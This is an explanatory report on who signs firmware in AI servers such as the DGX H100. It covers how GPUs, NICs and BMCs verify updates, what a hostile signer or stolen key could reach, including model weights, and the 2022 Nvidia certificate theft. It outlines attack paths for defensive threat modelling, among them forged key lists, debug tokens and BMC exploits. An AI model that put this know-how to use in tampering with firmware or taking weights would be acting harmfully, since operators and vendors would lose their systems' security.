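# Firmware signing keys and vendor update authority in AI accelerators

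## What is firmware signing, and why must an AI operator trust the signer?

Firmware is the code that runs on a device's own processors, below the operating system. An AI server contains many such processors, including those in its computing chips, its network cards, and the controller that turns the machine on and off. The companies that make these parts sign their firmware by attaching a value computed with a secret key, and the device refuses code that lacks a valid value. Signing keeps out forged code, but it also gives whoever holds the key lasting power over every machine that accepts it. Those machines include AI servers that hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

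### Where the weights sit

When a server that runs a large language model starts up, its software copies the weights from the host's ordinary memory into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the graphics processing unit (GPU), the accelerator chip that does the arithmetic. The weights stay there while the service runs, and the GPU reads them again for every pass through the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes them as plaintext throughout, because encrypting HBM would slow down every read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security hardware in Nvidia's H100, also states that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory before the chip can work on them. Even if an operator encrypts the weights on disk and on the network, they are readable in GPU memory during use.

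Confidential computing is a hardware mode that shuts the machine's owner out of a customer's virtual machine and GPU. It reduces the need to trust the firmware signer less than its name suggests. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the mode protects weights on the CPU, on the links between chips and in GPU memory. But Jain and colleagues note that the protection in GPU memory consists of access control, and the data there remains in plaintext. Firmware helps enforce that access control.

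### What GPU, NIC and BMC firmware can reach

All firmware on the H100 GPU is "authored and signed by NVIDIA", according to the company's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The chip verifies this code before running it. The firmware configures the firewall that keeps outsiders from accessing the GPU, and it wipes memory before a new user gets the device. Gu and colleagues traced other firmware activity on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources and copies data between GPU memory and the host when the driver requests it. They counted 4,394 such transfers over the life of one confidential virtual machine, 453 of them reads. The transfers they timed ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes, and the researchers did not alter the firmware, which is closed. The firmware therefore reads protected GPU memory as part of its normal operation, but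 its ability to copy out a whole model is an inference from these results.

GPU firmware may also be able to access memory outside the GPU. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) normally limits which parts of host memory a device can access. *Packet Chasing* (2019) describes an earlier attack in which Zhu and colleagues got past the IOMMU, compromised the GPU driver and then used GPU microcode, a low-level kind of firmware, to gain full access to the CPU's physical memory.

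The network interface card (NIC) connects the server to the network, which in large deployments also carries pieces of the model between racks. The NIC moves data in and out of host memory without involving the CPU, which is called direct memory access (DMA). *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) treats compromised device firmware that overwrites memory through DMA as a threat in principle, and an accident at Meta shows that firmware can cause such overwrites. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) reports silent data corruption in a storage service, only on hosts with Meta's own new NIC. The NIC's firmware would set up an address translation, write to host memory, and then switch the translation off. Under load it sometimes switched the translation off too early, and the write landed at the untranslated address. Many workloads ran with the IOMMU in passthrough mode, which allowed the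 stray write instead of raising a fault. These were general-purpose servers and the corruption was accidental, but malicious firmware could presumably make such writes deliberately wherever operators configure the IOMMU the same way.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate small computer that controls power, remote administration and firmware updates, and it works even when the operating system does not. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends and wrote nine working exploits. Once in control of the BMC, the team used its remote keyboard and screen to change the boot parameters and get a command shell on the host without a password. The team also wrote to the flash chip that holds the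 host's boot settings and turned off Secure Boot, which checks what the machine loads at startup. Nvidia's DGX H100 systems also rely on BMCs. Nertney lists GPU firmware updates among the things a BMC can reach, though the H100 closes the paths to customer data when confidential computing is on.

| Device | Documented access | Inference about hostile firmware |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Copies data into and out of GPU memory and configures the GPU's firewall (Gu and colleagues; Nertney) | Could copy out the weights, or change them while the model runs |
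| NIC | Wrote to the wrong host memory by accident (Gupta and colleagues) | Could copy weights from host memory or from unencrypted traffic, unless the IOMMU blocks it |
| BMC | Gave testers a host shell and let them disable Secure Boot (NVIDIA) | Could take the weights through the operating system as the server loads them |

The right-hand column shows what is possible, not how often it happens. When Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* appeared in March 2024, there were few reports of successful attacks on GPUs by any route, and the one recent example was a flaw in a driver for Arm's mobile graphics chips.

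### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key (the signing key) and builds the public key, or a fingerprint of it, into the device. Each release then involves three steps.

1. The vendor runs the firmware image *m* through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest, *h = H(m)*. Changing a single bit of the image changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest.
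2. The vendor combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature *s*, and ships *s* along with the image.
3. The device hashes the image it received and uses the public key to test whether *s* fits that digest. If it does, the device runs the code.

In RSA, a common scheme, the signature is *s = h^d mod n*, and the device checks that *s^e mod n* equals *h* (real systems also add padding). The numbers *e* and *n* are public, but computing the private number *d* from them would require factoring *n*, which no one can do with today's computers for keys of the usual size.

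Cooper, Regenscheid and Souppaya write in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a signature proves that nobody modified the code and identifies who signed it. When a device verifies a signature, it confirms only that someone applied a particular private key to that exact firmware image. The signature identifies the vendor only if nobody else can use the key, which the device cannot check.

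A valid signature does not prove that the code is safe. The device checks only that the signature matches the code's digest, so a signed release with a serious bug will pass, as will a signed internal test build that the vendor never meant to release.

### Signing, distributing and installing

Update authority is the power to decide which firmware a device receives and runs. It has three parts: signing the image, distributing it, and installing it on the machine. Different people often hold these parts.

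Nvidia, for example, signs the GSP firmware. The files come with the driver, as Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that they were also added to the shared repository from which Linux distributions take firmware and pass it on to users. An administrator then decides which driver version the server loads. TechTarget describes the same division of duties, in which the manufacturer authenticates an update and the system's owner authorizes it.

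In a large fleet, the ability to install firmware puts a great deal of power in one place. At Meta, an operator creates an upgrade "campaign" by naming a firmware version, a component and a set of hosts. Software then drains the hosts of work, flashes the new version and returns them to service. Gupta and colleagues say that this system performed tens of thousands of upgrades in its first year and helped cut the time for a fleet-wide rollout from about 60 days to under four weeks. They built it to deliver fixes faster, but anyone who took it over could install firmware just as quickly.

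Even so, an attacker usually needs more than one part. Suppose that an intruder controls the host of an H100 server completely. Gu and colleagues include this case in their threat model: the intruder may write new firmware to the GPU, either from the host or through the BMC. That is full power to install. But at the next start the chip checks the signature on the new image, finds that it does not fit, and refuses to run it. Now turn the case around. A thief in another country has the vendor's signing key and no access to any server. The thief can produce a perfect image, and no machine will load it, because nobody delivers it. Put the two together and the modified firmware runs. (The exceptions matter. An intruder who can install may get by without the key if the device checks signatures badly, or if it still accepts an old signed version with a known hole.)

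The vendor is in a different position from either of them because it signs the updates, usually runs the first stage of distribution, and has customers who routinely install what it sends. If the vendor itself sends a harmful update, the operator's own maintenance staff carry out the third part, installation.

### How trust in a signer fails

NIST (2018) lists five threats to code signing: theft of the private key, issuance of unauthorized certificates, misplaced trust in certificates or keys, signing of unauthorized or malicious code, and insecure cryptography. An operator outside the vendor can group most of these into four failures: someone steals the key, someone misuses the signing service, the vendor signs something harmful, or the device checks signatures badly.

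Theft is the most familiar risk to signing keys in this industry because of the 2022 theft of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. A thief with a copy of a key can sign code on any computer at any time. The vendor's records won't show these signatures because they weren't made on the vendor's systems.

An attacker can misuse a signing service without stealing the key. NIST's *Security Considerations for Code Signing* describes a signing system that receives code, authenticates and authorizes the person submitting it, and then generates the signature. An intruder who uses an authorized engineer's account, or who adds code to the build before the engineer submits it, gets a genuine signature. Tighter protection of the key prevents neither attack, because the key never leaves secure storage.

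The vendor may also knowingly sign something harmful, either by choice or because a government compels it. NIST's list covers the signing of malicious code but does not mention compulsion, which is a risk inferred from who holds the key. That inference is hard to dismiss because every safeguard around a signing key exists to ensure that only the vendor can sign, and none of them would stop the vendor itself. The vendor could aim such an update at one customer, whose device could not distinguish it from an ordinary release.

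If a device checks signatures badly, the operator can end up running code that the vendor never approved, even if the vendor handled its signing key carefully. The device might use weak cryptography, accept a key that it should not, or have a bug in the checking code that lets an unsigned image through.

That leaves unauthorized certificates, which fit none of the four neatly. A code-signing certificate is a document from a certificate authority that ties a public key to a named publisher. If the authority issues one to an impostor, a device may accept the impostor's firmware even though the vendor kept its key safe and the device checked the signature correctly. This danger exists only where the device or operating system relies on such certificates instead of a key built into the hardware.

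### The signer in the trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. Based on the evidence above, this includes GPU firmware. Jain and colleagues, who scramble the layout of weights in GPU memory to make them harder to steal, assume that the firmware on the serving GPUs is trustworthy. They concede that an attacker who fully compromises it could defeat any defense like theirs.

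If the firmware belongs in the trusted computing base, so does whoever can replace it. The device would run any image signed with the signing key, including future ones, so an operator who checked every line of the current version and found no faults would still depend on what the key holder signs next month. NIST's guidance for server boot firmware comes close to this view. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* includes the keys that check updates in the "Root of Trust for Update", which the rest of the update process relies on without checking. Those are the public keys, which are stored in the server. The vendor holds the matching private keys, runs the build machines, and employs the people who may request a signature.

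A software inventory does not show who could sign replacement firmware for a GPU, and neither do Nvidia's command-line tool or attestation. The tool shows which version of GSP firmware a GPU is using. Attestation, in which the device signs a report of the firmware and settings it is running, gives stronger evidence of the same kind. Ordinary security monitoring does not provide this information either. According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), monitoring tools run above the BMC and may see little of what happens beneath the operating system.

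With confidential computing, a customer no longer has to trust the cloud company or its administrators with the model weights. The customer must still trust the firmware signer, and because fewer trusted parties remain, the security of the weights depends more on that signer.

Each time operators install an update, they decide again to run whatever the signer has approved. Refusing updates would protect them against a harmful future release that arrives through the normal channel, but it would leave every known vulnerability open and would not stop an intruder who has both a stolen key and access to the machine. After its work on BMCs, NVIDIA's security team advised operators to "patch aggressively". That is probably right for most of them, since the 18 vulnerabilities were real and a malicious signed update is, for now, mostly a possibility.

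## Whose keys does an AI server accept, and how does each chip check a signature?

Nvidia's DGX H100 is a complete AI server with eight H100 GPUs and parts from several companies. Nvidia's update guide lists the firmware version for each part, how long many of the updates take, and sometimes the part's maker, but not who signs the firmware. An operator has to work that out from other documents, which don't identify the signer for about half of the parts.

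### The parts of a DGX H100

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* (July 2026) divides the firmware between two trays. The GPU tray holds the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that link them, and supporting chips. The motherboard tray holds the BMC, the storage drives, the power supplies, and the system firmware that starts the host's processors. Both trays also contain PCIe switches and retimers, which carry data between chips. An older edition of the guide, Version 24.08.1, includes ConnectX-7 network cards and a BlueField-3, which is a network card with its own general-purpose processors. A full update of the motherboard tray takes about 85 minutes if the operator updates one part at a time.

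The July 2026 guide names eight outside suppliers: Intel, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and LiteOn. But the company that makes a part doesn't necessarily sign its firmware. A server company can order a part that accepts only firmware signed by the server company, or it can pass on the supplier's signed firmware unchanged.

For the machine as a whole, NVIDIA describes a feature called Secure Flash, which keeps unsigned and unverified firmware images off the system. NVIDIA also encrypts the images, with a different key for each class of firmware. The description doesn't identify the signing keys, and it covers checks when new firmware is written, not at each boot. The older DGX A100 validates firmware signatures at each boot, except for its power supply and support controllers.

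In the table below, "documented" means that Nvidia states who signs the firmware. "Probable" means that the signer is inferred, usually because Nvidia designed the part or placed an external root of trust (eRoT) in front of it. An eRoT is a separate chip that checks another component's firmware before that component starts.

| Component | What is known about it | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia part that checks its firmware at start | Nvidia (documented) |
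| NVLink switch (NVSwitch) | Nvidia part | Nvidia (probable) |
| ConnectX-7 NIC | Nvidia part; the ConnectX line can check each new image | Nvidia (probable) |
| BlueField-3 NIC | Nvidia part; secured models check firmware at start | Nvidia (documented for secured models) |
| Intel NICs | Intel makes them | Unknown |
| BMC | Has its own eRoT | Nvidia (probable) |
| eRoT | Nvidia issues its identity certificates on related systems | Nvidia (probable) |
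| System firmware | Has its own eRoT | Nvidia (probable) |
| Processor microcode | No entry in the update guide | Unknown, presumably the processor's maker |
| Programmable logic | Two listed parts on the motherboard tray, one on the GPU tray | Unknown |
| Storage drives | Samsung, Micron and Kioxia make them | Unknown |
| PCIe switches and retimers | Broadcom and Astera Labs make the named models | Unknown |
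| Power supplies | Delta and LiteOn make them | Unknown |
| Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys | The guide gives only version numbers | Unknown |

Some of these unknowns matter more than others. If the operator encrypts the weights on disk, hostile drive firmware can read only ciphertext. Hostile firmware in a PCIe switch is more worrying, because weights may pass through the switch unencrypted on their way to a GPU. The risk from programmable logic chips, whose circuits are set up by a configuration file, is harder to judge. These chips often handle power and reset signals, but the guide doesn't describe what they do in this machine.

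The company that signs BMC firmware may not have written all of it. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1* includes BMC fixes for possible vulnerabilities that AMI (American Megatrends) reported, which suggests that at least some of the code comes from AMI. If NVIDIA signs the finished image, its signature covers any mistakes in AMI's code as well as in its own.

### How an Ampere GPU checks its firmware

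The best public account of how the GPU itself checks signatures comes from Linux developers writing nova-core, an open driver for Nvidia GPUs that has to take part in the GPU's startup. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the microcontrollers inside the GPU, which Nvidia calls Falcons. It covers Ampere, the generation before the H100. The two Falcons that matter most here are the GSP and SEC2, a security engine.

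Code on a Falcon runs at one of three levels: heavy-secure, light-secure or non-secure. Heavy-secure code has "access to pretty much everything on the chip". The hardware itself verifies heavy-secure code, and heavy-secure code then verifies the rest. On an Ampere GPU the sequence goes like this:

1. The driver on the host points SEC2 to a heavy-secure program called Booter, and SEC2 copies the program from host memory into its own.
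2. SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter's signature. The boot ROM is read-only code inside the chip, so no update can replace it.
3. Booter checks the signature on GSP-RM, the GSP's main firmware, and starts it on the GSP at the light-secure level.

Another heavy-secure program, FWSEC, has already run by then. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes it as code in the graphics card's ROM that runs after every reset. FWSEC verifies firmware and loads it onto the other microcontrollers. It also sets aside a protected region of memory that only heavy-secure code can access. Its image carries 384-byte RSA-3K signatures, which use a key of about 3,000 bits.

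The driver can deliver a heavy-secure program to the hardware for checking, but it normally can't load light-secure code itself. Later in startup, after Booter has finished, SEC2 needs a new light-secure program, and nothing on the chip can load it at that point. So the GSP briefly stops its own firmware, runs a heavy-secure program that loads SEC2's new code, and then resumes its firmware.

An attacker who fully controls the host therefore controls how the files are delivered but still needs valid signatures. The key that signs heavy-secure code is the most valuable, since a hostile Booter could skip the check on GSP-RM. The kernel documentation doesn't show whether Nvidia uses the same key for both levels.

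### The shorter check on Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper is the generation of the H100, and Blackwell came after it. Both have a dedicated security processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which replaces most of the Ampere sequence. It starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power and doesn't depend on the host's processor. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out what happens next:

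1. The driver waits until the FSP has finished its own secure boot.
2. The driver sends the FSP one message. It contains the address in host memory of the next firmware stage (the FMC), a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key, a signature and the startup parameters for the GSP.
3. The FSP verifies the signature against the supplied key and hash.
4. If the signature fits, the FSP starts the FMC, which authenticates GSP-RM and launches it.
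5. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

In NVIDIA's driver code (2026), the hash is 48 bytes, and the key and signature are up to 384 bytes each. The code also shows that the public key is a section of the firmware file, next to the signature it is meant to check.

This check alone can't show that an image is genuine, because anyone can make a key pair. An attacker can write a malicious image *m′* and generate a new RSA key pair, with public numbers *n′* and *e′* and private number *d′*. The attacker then computes *s′ = H(m′)^d′ mod n′* and puts the image, the new public key and the signature in one file. When the chip raises *s′* to the power *e′* modulo *n′*, it gets *H(m′)*, so the check passes.

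To keep the attacker out, the FSP must also check the supplied key against something already inside the chip, possibly a copy of the key in ROM, a fingerprint of it in fuses, or a known key at the end of a certificate chain. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this step. The chip almost certainly has some such anchor, since Nertney's white paper states that Nvidia signs all H100 firmware and that the chip verifies it. The anchor's form matters to an operator because it determines how many keys the chip accepts and whether Nvidia could ever replace one.

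The documentation also doesn't describe the FSP copying the FMC image out of host memory before checking it. The FSP needs to check and run that same copy, because a hostile host can change its own memory at any time and could otherwise swap the image between the check and the start. The documentation doesn't say which key the FMC uses to authenticate GSP-RM either.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) works around gaps like these by combining experiments with fragments from many sources, and it relies on reasoned speculation where there is no direct information. The H100 has also had some independent testing. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that it passed validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. Corsec was Nvidia's partner in the process, so it has an interest in the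 result. The validation gives some assurance about the GPU's cryptography, but it doesn't audit who can use Nvidia's signing keys.

### How BlueField anchors its key in fuses

Nvidia's BlueField documentation includes the step missing from its GPU documentation. BlueField is a line of network cards that run their own operating system on Arm processors. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the public key is stored outside the chip, as it is with the FSP's firmware file, but the chip holds a hash of that key in e-fuses, tiny elements that a manufacturer can set once and never reset.

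At startup, the BlueField's boot ROM reads the public key *K* from outside the chip, computes its hash *H(K)*, and compares the result with the value in the fuses. A substitute key gives a different hash, so the boot stops or enters a special state. If the hash matches, the ROM uses *K* to verify the first piece of startup code. Each piece then verifies the next before running it.

Fuses are expensive in chip area, and a hash takes much less space than an RSA key while protecting it just as well.

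Secured BlueField cards come with firmware and software that Nvidia has signed with its own keys. An operator can identify such a card by querying its life cycle, which should read "GA Secured". The fuses permanently tie the card to its signer. If they hold only the hash of Nvidia's public key, the operator can't appoint another signer for the first stage, or rewrite that fuse value to revoke the matching private key if it is stolen.

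### The external root of trust

An H100 board can have a second chip that checks the firmware before the FSP does. The clearest description is in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The replies are detailed and link to recorded talks, but they are less authoritative than a specification.

The eRoT controls the board's flash memory, which stores the FSP's firmware, and governs updates to that memory. When the board gets power, the eRoT starts first, reads the flash and authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates it again. Trust then passes from the FSP to the GSP and on to SEC2.

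Two checks help if one chip has a bug, but they don't necessarily require two signers. If both chips accept the same Nvidia key, a thief who has that key can pass both checks with one signature. If Nvidia uses separate keys, the thief needs both, but Nvidia could still sign any firmware it liked. The forum thread doesn't cover which keys the two chips use.

Microchip seems to supply the hardware that checks Nvidia's firmware on these boards, which would put that chip's design in the operator's trusted computing base. An update file in Dell's *PowerEdge: XE8640 GPU ERoT Update Failed* has both "H100_SXM5_EROT" and "cec1736" in its name, and the CEC1736 is a configurable root-of-trust chip that Microchip (2022) announced in May 2022. The file name doesn't show who signs the code that runs on the chip.

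Dell's page describes a failed update to the eRoT, the chip that checks the GPU's firmware. The Linux kernel had blocked direct access to PCI devices because Secure Boot was on, so the installer couldn't reach the eRoT. Dell's solution begins with disabling Secure Boot, which checks the host's own startup code.

The DGX H100 has separate eRoTs for its BMC and its system firmware, and the GPU tray has eRoT firmware too. For its switch systems, Nvidia lists eRoTs for the BMC, the programmable logic, the processor's startup firmware and the NVSwitch chips, and says that each one measures both itself and the component it protects. Every eRoT identifies itself with a certificate that leads back to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia supports no alternative (NVIDIA, 2026). These certificates prove which device is reporting and don't sign firmware, but they mean that the operator relies on Nvidia for the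 device's identity as well as its code.

### Settings that a firmware signature doesn't cover

Someone can change how a GPU behaves without replacing any firmware. On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP has an interface called Product Reconfiguration Control, which Linux kernel documentation describes as a way to read and modify the device's configuration. The settings, which Nvidia calls "knobs", include memory error correction, NVLink connections between GPUs, the mode that divides a GPU among virtual machines, and confidential computing mode.

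Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a persistent value, which is stored in an area of the card called InfoROM and applies on later boots. Before loading any firmware at startup, the nova-core driver reads one knob to find out whether the GPU should run in virtual-machine mode.

A signature covers the firmware image, not the settings of these knobs. Two GPUs can run identical, properly signed firmware while only one has confidential computing switched on. That difference matters as much as the firmware version to a customer who wants to keep the weights from the cloud provider. The kernel documentation doesn't explain who may change each knob or whether a change needs its own authorization, so the interface could be well guarded. Even if it is, an operator has to check settings and firmware separately.

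### What a ConnectX card checks

ConnectX cards are Nvidia's main line of NICs. On older cards, the update tool wrote directly to the flash chip and did the checking itself, so anyone who controlled the host could replace the tool. From the ConnectX-4 onward, cards can use what NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* calls secure firmware. The firmware already running on the card blocks direct access to the flash and examines each new image before activating it. It accepts the image only if all of these are true:

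- the signature fits a key that the running firmware recognizes;
- the image is for the same device model;
- the new firmware also enforces secure updates;
- the version isn't on a list of forbidden versions.

The check on the device model stops an operator from installing a genuine image on the wrong card, where it might fail or behave in untested ways. The third condition stops someone from installing a signed but unprotected image and then using it to load whatever they want.

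Signatures use either a 2,048-bit RSA key with a SHA-256 digest or a 4,096-bit RSA key with a SHA-512 digest. One image can carry both signatures so that cards with either older or newer firmware can verify it. The signing tool also works with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the private key.

The firmware image contains a list of up to eight accepted public keys, each with its own rights. One setting allows a key to sign firmware, another concerns debug tokens, and two more appear to cover stored configuration. Because the running firmware determines which keys are accepted, each release can change who can sign the next one. A single malicious update could remove Nvidia's key or add the attacker's, which would let the attacker's later updates pass the check without any further theft. This risk is inferred from how the list works, not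 from a reported attack.

Customers can use the same mechanism to sign images with their own keys. In the procedure NVIDIA publishes, they fill the eight slots with their public keys, adjust the forbidden versions if necessary, and then sign the image. However, a card that accepts only NVIDIA's keys should reject the customer's first image, so the customer presumably needs NVIDIA's help or a card that left the factory with different settings.

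Some cards don't enforce these checks. Their security type still permits direct flash access, so the tool can install an unsigned image. An operator can query a card and look for "secure-fw" among its security attributes, which indicates that the card checks firmware during updates. If someone instead removes the flash chip and rewrites it, only a check at startup, like BlueField's, would catch the change.

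### What debug tokens unlock

Secure firmware blocks many of the tools engineers would use to diagnose a card that has failed at a customer's site. A debug token is a vendor-signed authorization that unlocks these tools on a particular device. Nvidia's debug token for ConnectX is the "CS token".

A CS token unblocks several diagnostic commands, including ones that dump received packets and the queues of work waiting on the card. One command has a name that refers to reading host memory, and another writes to the card's record of a connection. The token also restores write access to the card's internal registers, which are read-only under secure firmware. Even with a token, the tools can't write directly to the flash or modify the boot image.

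These powers are considerable in an AI cluster, where a NIC may carry parts of a model between machines. Someone with a token and administrative access to the host might be able to read that traffic, or some of the host's memory, without changing the firmware, so an inventory of firmware versions would look normal.

Nvidia probably issues the CS tokens for cards that carry its own keys, though its documentation doesn't name the issuer. The evidence is in the key list, where each key has a setting called "cs_token_en". The procedure for customers sets it to zero on all eight of their keys, so a customer can take over firmware signing without being able to approve tokens. A card that lists only the customer's keys would presumably accept no CS tokens, which would protect it from misuse but make it harder to repair.

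### Why Microsoft can be a signer too

Some of the code stored on a graphics card or NIC runs on the host's processor. A server may need a driver for the card before the operating system loads, for instance to show a picture or to boot over the network. The card carries that driver in its option ROM, and the host's system firmware copies it into memory and runs it.

Linux kernel documentation gives an example of an Nvidia Ampere ROM that holds a display driver for the host in one image and secure firmware for the GPU's microcontrollers in others. The GPU checks its own firmware as described above, and the host checks the display driver separately, with different keys.

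The host's check is part of Secure Boot. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains the hierarchy behind it:

- The Platform Key sits at the top and usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer.
- Key Enrollment Keys (KEKs) authorize changes to the lists of allowed and disallowed signatures. Microsoft usually holds one, and manufacturers may hold others.
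- The allowed list (DB) contains the certificates whose signatures the host accepts. The disallowed list (DBX) contains what it must reject.

A card maker wants its product to work in servers from many companies, but it can't ask each company to add the card maker's certificate. Microsoft's certificates are already in every Windows machine that supports Secure Boot, so the card maker sends its driver to Microsoft, which signs it. From October 2025 through June 2026, Microsoft arranged to return two signed files for each approved submission, one under its 2011 certificate and one under the 2023 replacement.

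Microsoft's 2011 certificate covered both option ROMs and third-party boot loaders. Microsoft has split these into two certificates, so a server can accept drivers from add-in cards without accepting every boot loader that Microsoft has signed for another company. The 2011 certificate expired on June 27, 2026, but old cards still work. On an event page from Poulsen (2026), a Microsoft employee told a user with older Nvidia and AMD cards that the certificate would continue to validate already-signed option ROMs.

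All of this depends on the host checking the signature. Microsoft's *UEFI Validation Option ROM Guidance* records that TianoCore, a widely used open-source base for system firmware, ran every option ROM by default, regardless of its signature. This was still the default in August 2013, and manufacturers had to override it themselves. The guidance describes a simple test in which the tester empties the allowed list, turns on Secure Boot and plugs in a graphics card with a monitor attached. If a picture appears, the firmware isn't checking option ROM signatures.

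On the DGX H100, Nvidia owns the Platform Key. Its July 2026 update added Microsoft's 2023 KEK, which Nvidia had signed with that key. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* describes the same change for a Blackwell server. Since anyone with a KEK can alter both lists, Microsoft has the cryptographic authority to decide which code the host accepts before the operating system starts, though it would still need a way to deliver the change to the machine. The operator may be able to take control of the key hierarchy from Nvidia, because Nvidia's DGX H100 user guide includes a procedure for changing the Platform Key.

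It is less certain whether Microsoft signs the option ROMs in this server. The H100 is a data center GPU with no display output, so it may not carry the display driver found in the Ampere example. The network cards are more likely to have Microsoft-signed option ROMs, because NVIDIA provides a network boot driver for them that supports Secure Boot. As the owner of the Platform Key, NVIDIA could also add its own certificate to the allowed list and omit Microsoft's.

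Nvidia's fuses anchor the first stages of a BlueField card's startup. The card's Arm processors then load an operating system under Secure Boot, which can also use Microsoft's signature. According to NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)*, the default configuration works with Ubuntu or with any boot loader that Microsoft has signed.

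## What did the 2022 Nvidia theft expose?

In February 2022, intruders copied internal files from Nvidia and leaked some of them, including two code-signing certificates. Within days, other people were using the certificates to sign malware as Nvidia. The certificates were for Windows drivers and programs. Nvidia's GPUs check their firmware by a separate mechanism, and press reports on the theft don't mention a leak of the keys it uses.

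### The intrusion and the leak

Nvidia became aware of the intrusion on February 23, according to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022). The next day, an extortion group called Lapsus$ said it had had administrative access to several Nvidia systems for about a week. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reports that the group claimed to have taken 1 TB of data, including hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware, private tools and "everything about Falcon", the GPU's internal microcontrollers.

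In its first public demand, the group asked Nvidia for a firmware update instead of money. The update would remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from all of Nvidia's 30-series graphics cards. Sophos' *Ransomware with a difference* reproduces the message, in which the group threatened to leak its "hw folder", which presumably held the hardware designs.

By February 28, Lapsus$ had released a first archive. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) reports that it was 18.8 GB and unpacked to 75 GB in more than 400,000 files, mostly source code. The group also leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*.

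On March 1 the group made a new demand, threatening to publish Nvidia's chip designs unless the company made the drivers for all its cards open source by that Friday, March 4 (Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* quotes the message). Nvidia confirmed the same day that an attacker had taken employee passwords and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and was leaking it online. The company didn't name the attacker (Cybersecurity Dive, 2022).

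The certificates came to public attention when Bill Demirkapi, a security engineer at Zoom, warned about them on March 3, according to the security company Venafi. Within hours, other researchers found malware signed with them. On March 8, Nvidia added the certificates' serial numbers and validity dates to its notice and advised customers not to trust expired certificates. By then, Lapsus$'s deadline for the drivers had passed, and the group had moved on to leaking files from Samsung.

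Much of what people repeat about the theft comes only from the thieves:

| Matter | Claim by Lapsus$ | What Nvidia or others confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | About 1 TB | Nvidia confirmed a theft but not its size |
| Contents | Schematics, source code, firmware, Falcon documents | Nvidia confirmed passwords and some proprietary information; the first archive was mostly source code (TechPowerUp) |
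| Mining limiter | The group had a working bypass | The group released a tool, but Nvidia didn't confirm that it worked |
| Retaliation | Nvidia hacked the group back with ransomware | Nvidia made no statement on this |

Nvidia stated that it had no evidence of ransomware on its own systems, but this does not establish whether it attacked the group's systems. Deepwatch, another security company, reported both the claim of such an attack and Nvidia's statement. The group was extorting Nvidia, so it had an obvious reason to exaggerate the amount taken. The first archive was about 2% of the claimed total, or 7.5% once unpacked.

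### The mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers struggled to find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded users for running calculations. Nvidia responded that February by adding a limiter, which it later called Lite Hash Rate (LHR), to its new GeForce RTX 3060 card. When the limiter detected Ethereum mining, it halved the card's mining speed.

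The driver, the chip and the card's firmware together enforced the RTX 3060's mining limit. The scheme relied on signature checks for both the driver and the card's BIOS, the firmware that starts the card, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). Nvidia's head of communications described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the BIOS, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. In principle, then, the card would accept a driver or BIOS without the limit only if Nvidia had produced it.

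In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally included code for internal development in driver 470.05, which it released to developers and to members of Microsoft's program for testing early versions of Windows. Nvidia said the code "removes the hash rate limiter on RTX 3060 in some configurations". The cards accepted the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already on other websites. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the throttle, but miners could keep using 470.05 indefinitely. Smith points out that the damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the motherboard. Even so, one mistaken release undid most of a protection that Nvidia had advertised a month earlier, without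 anyone stealing a key.

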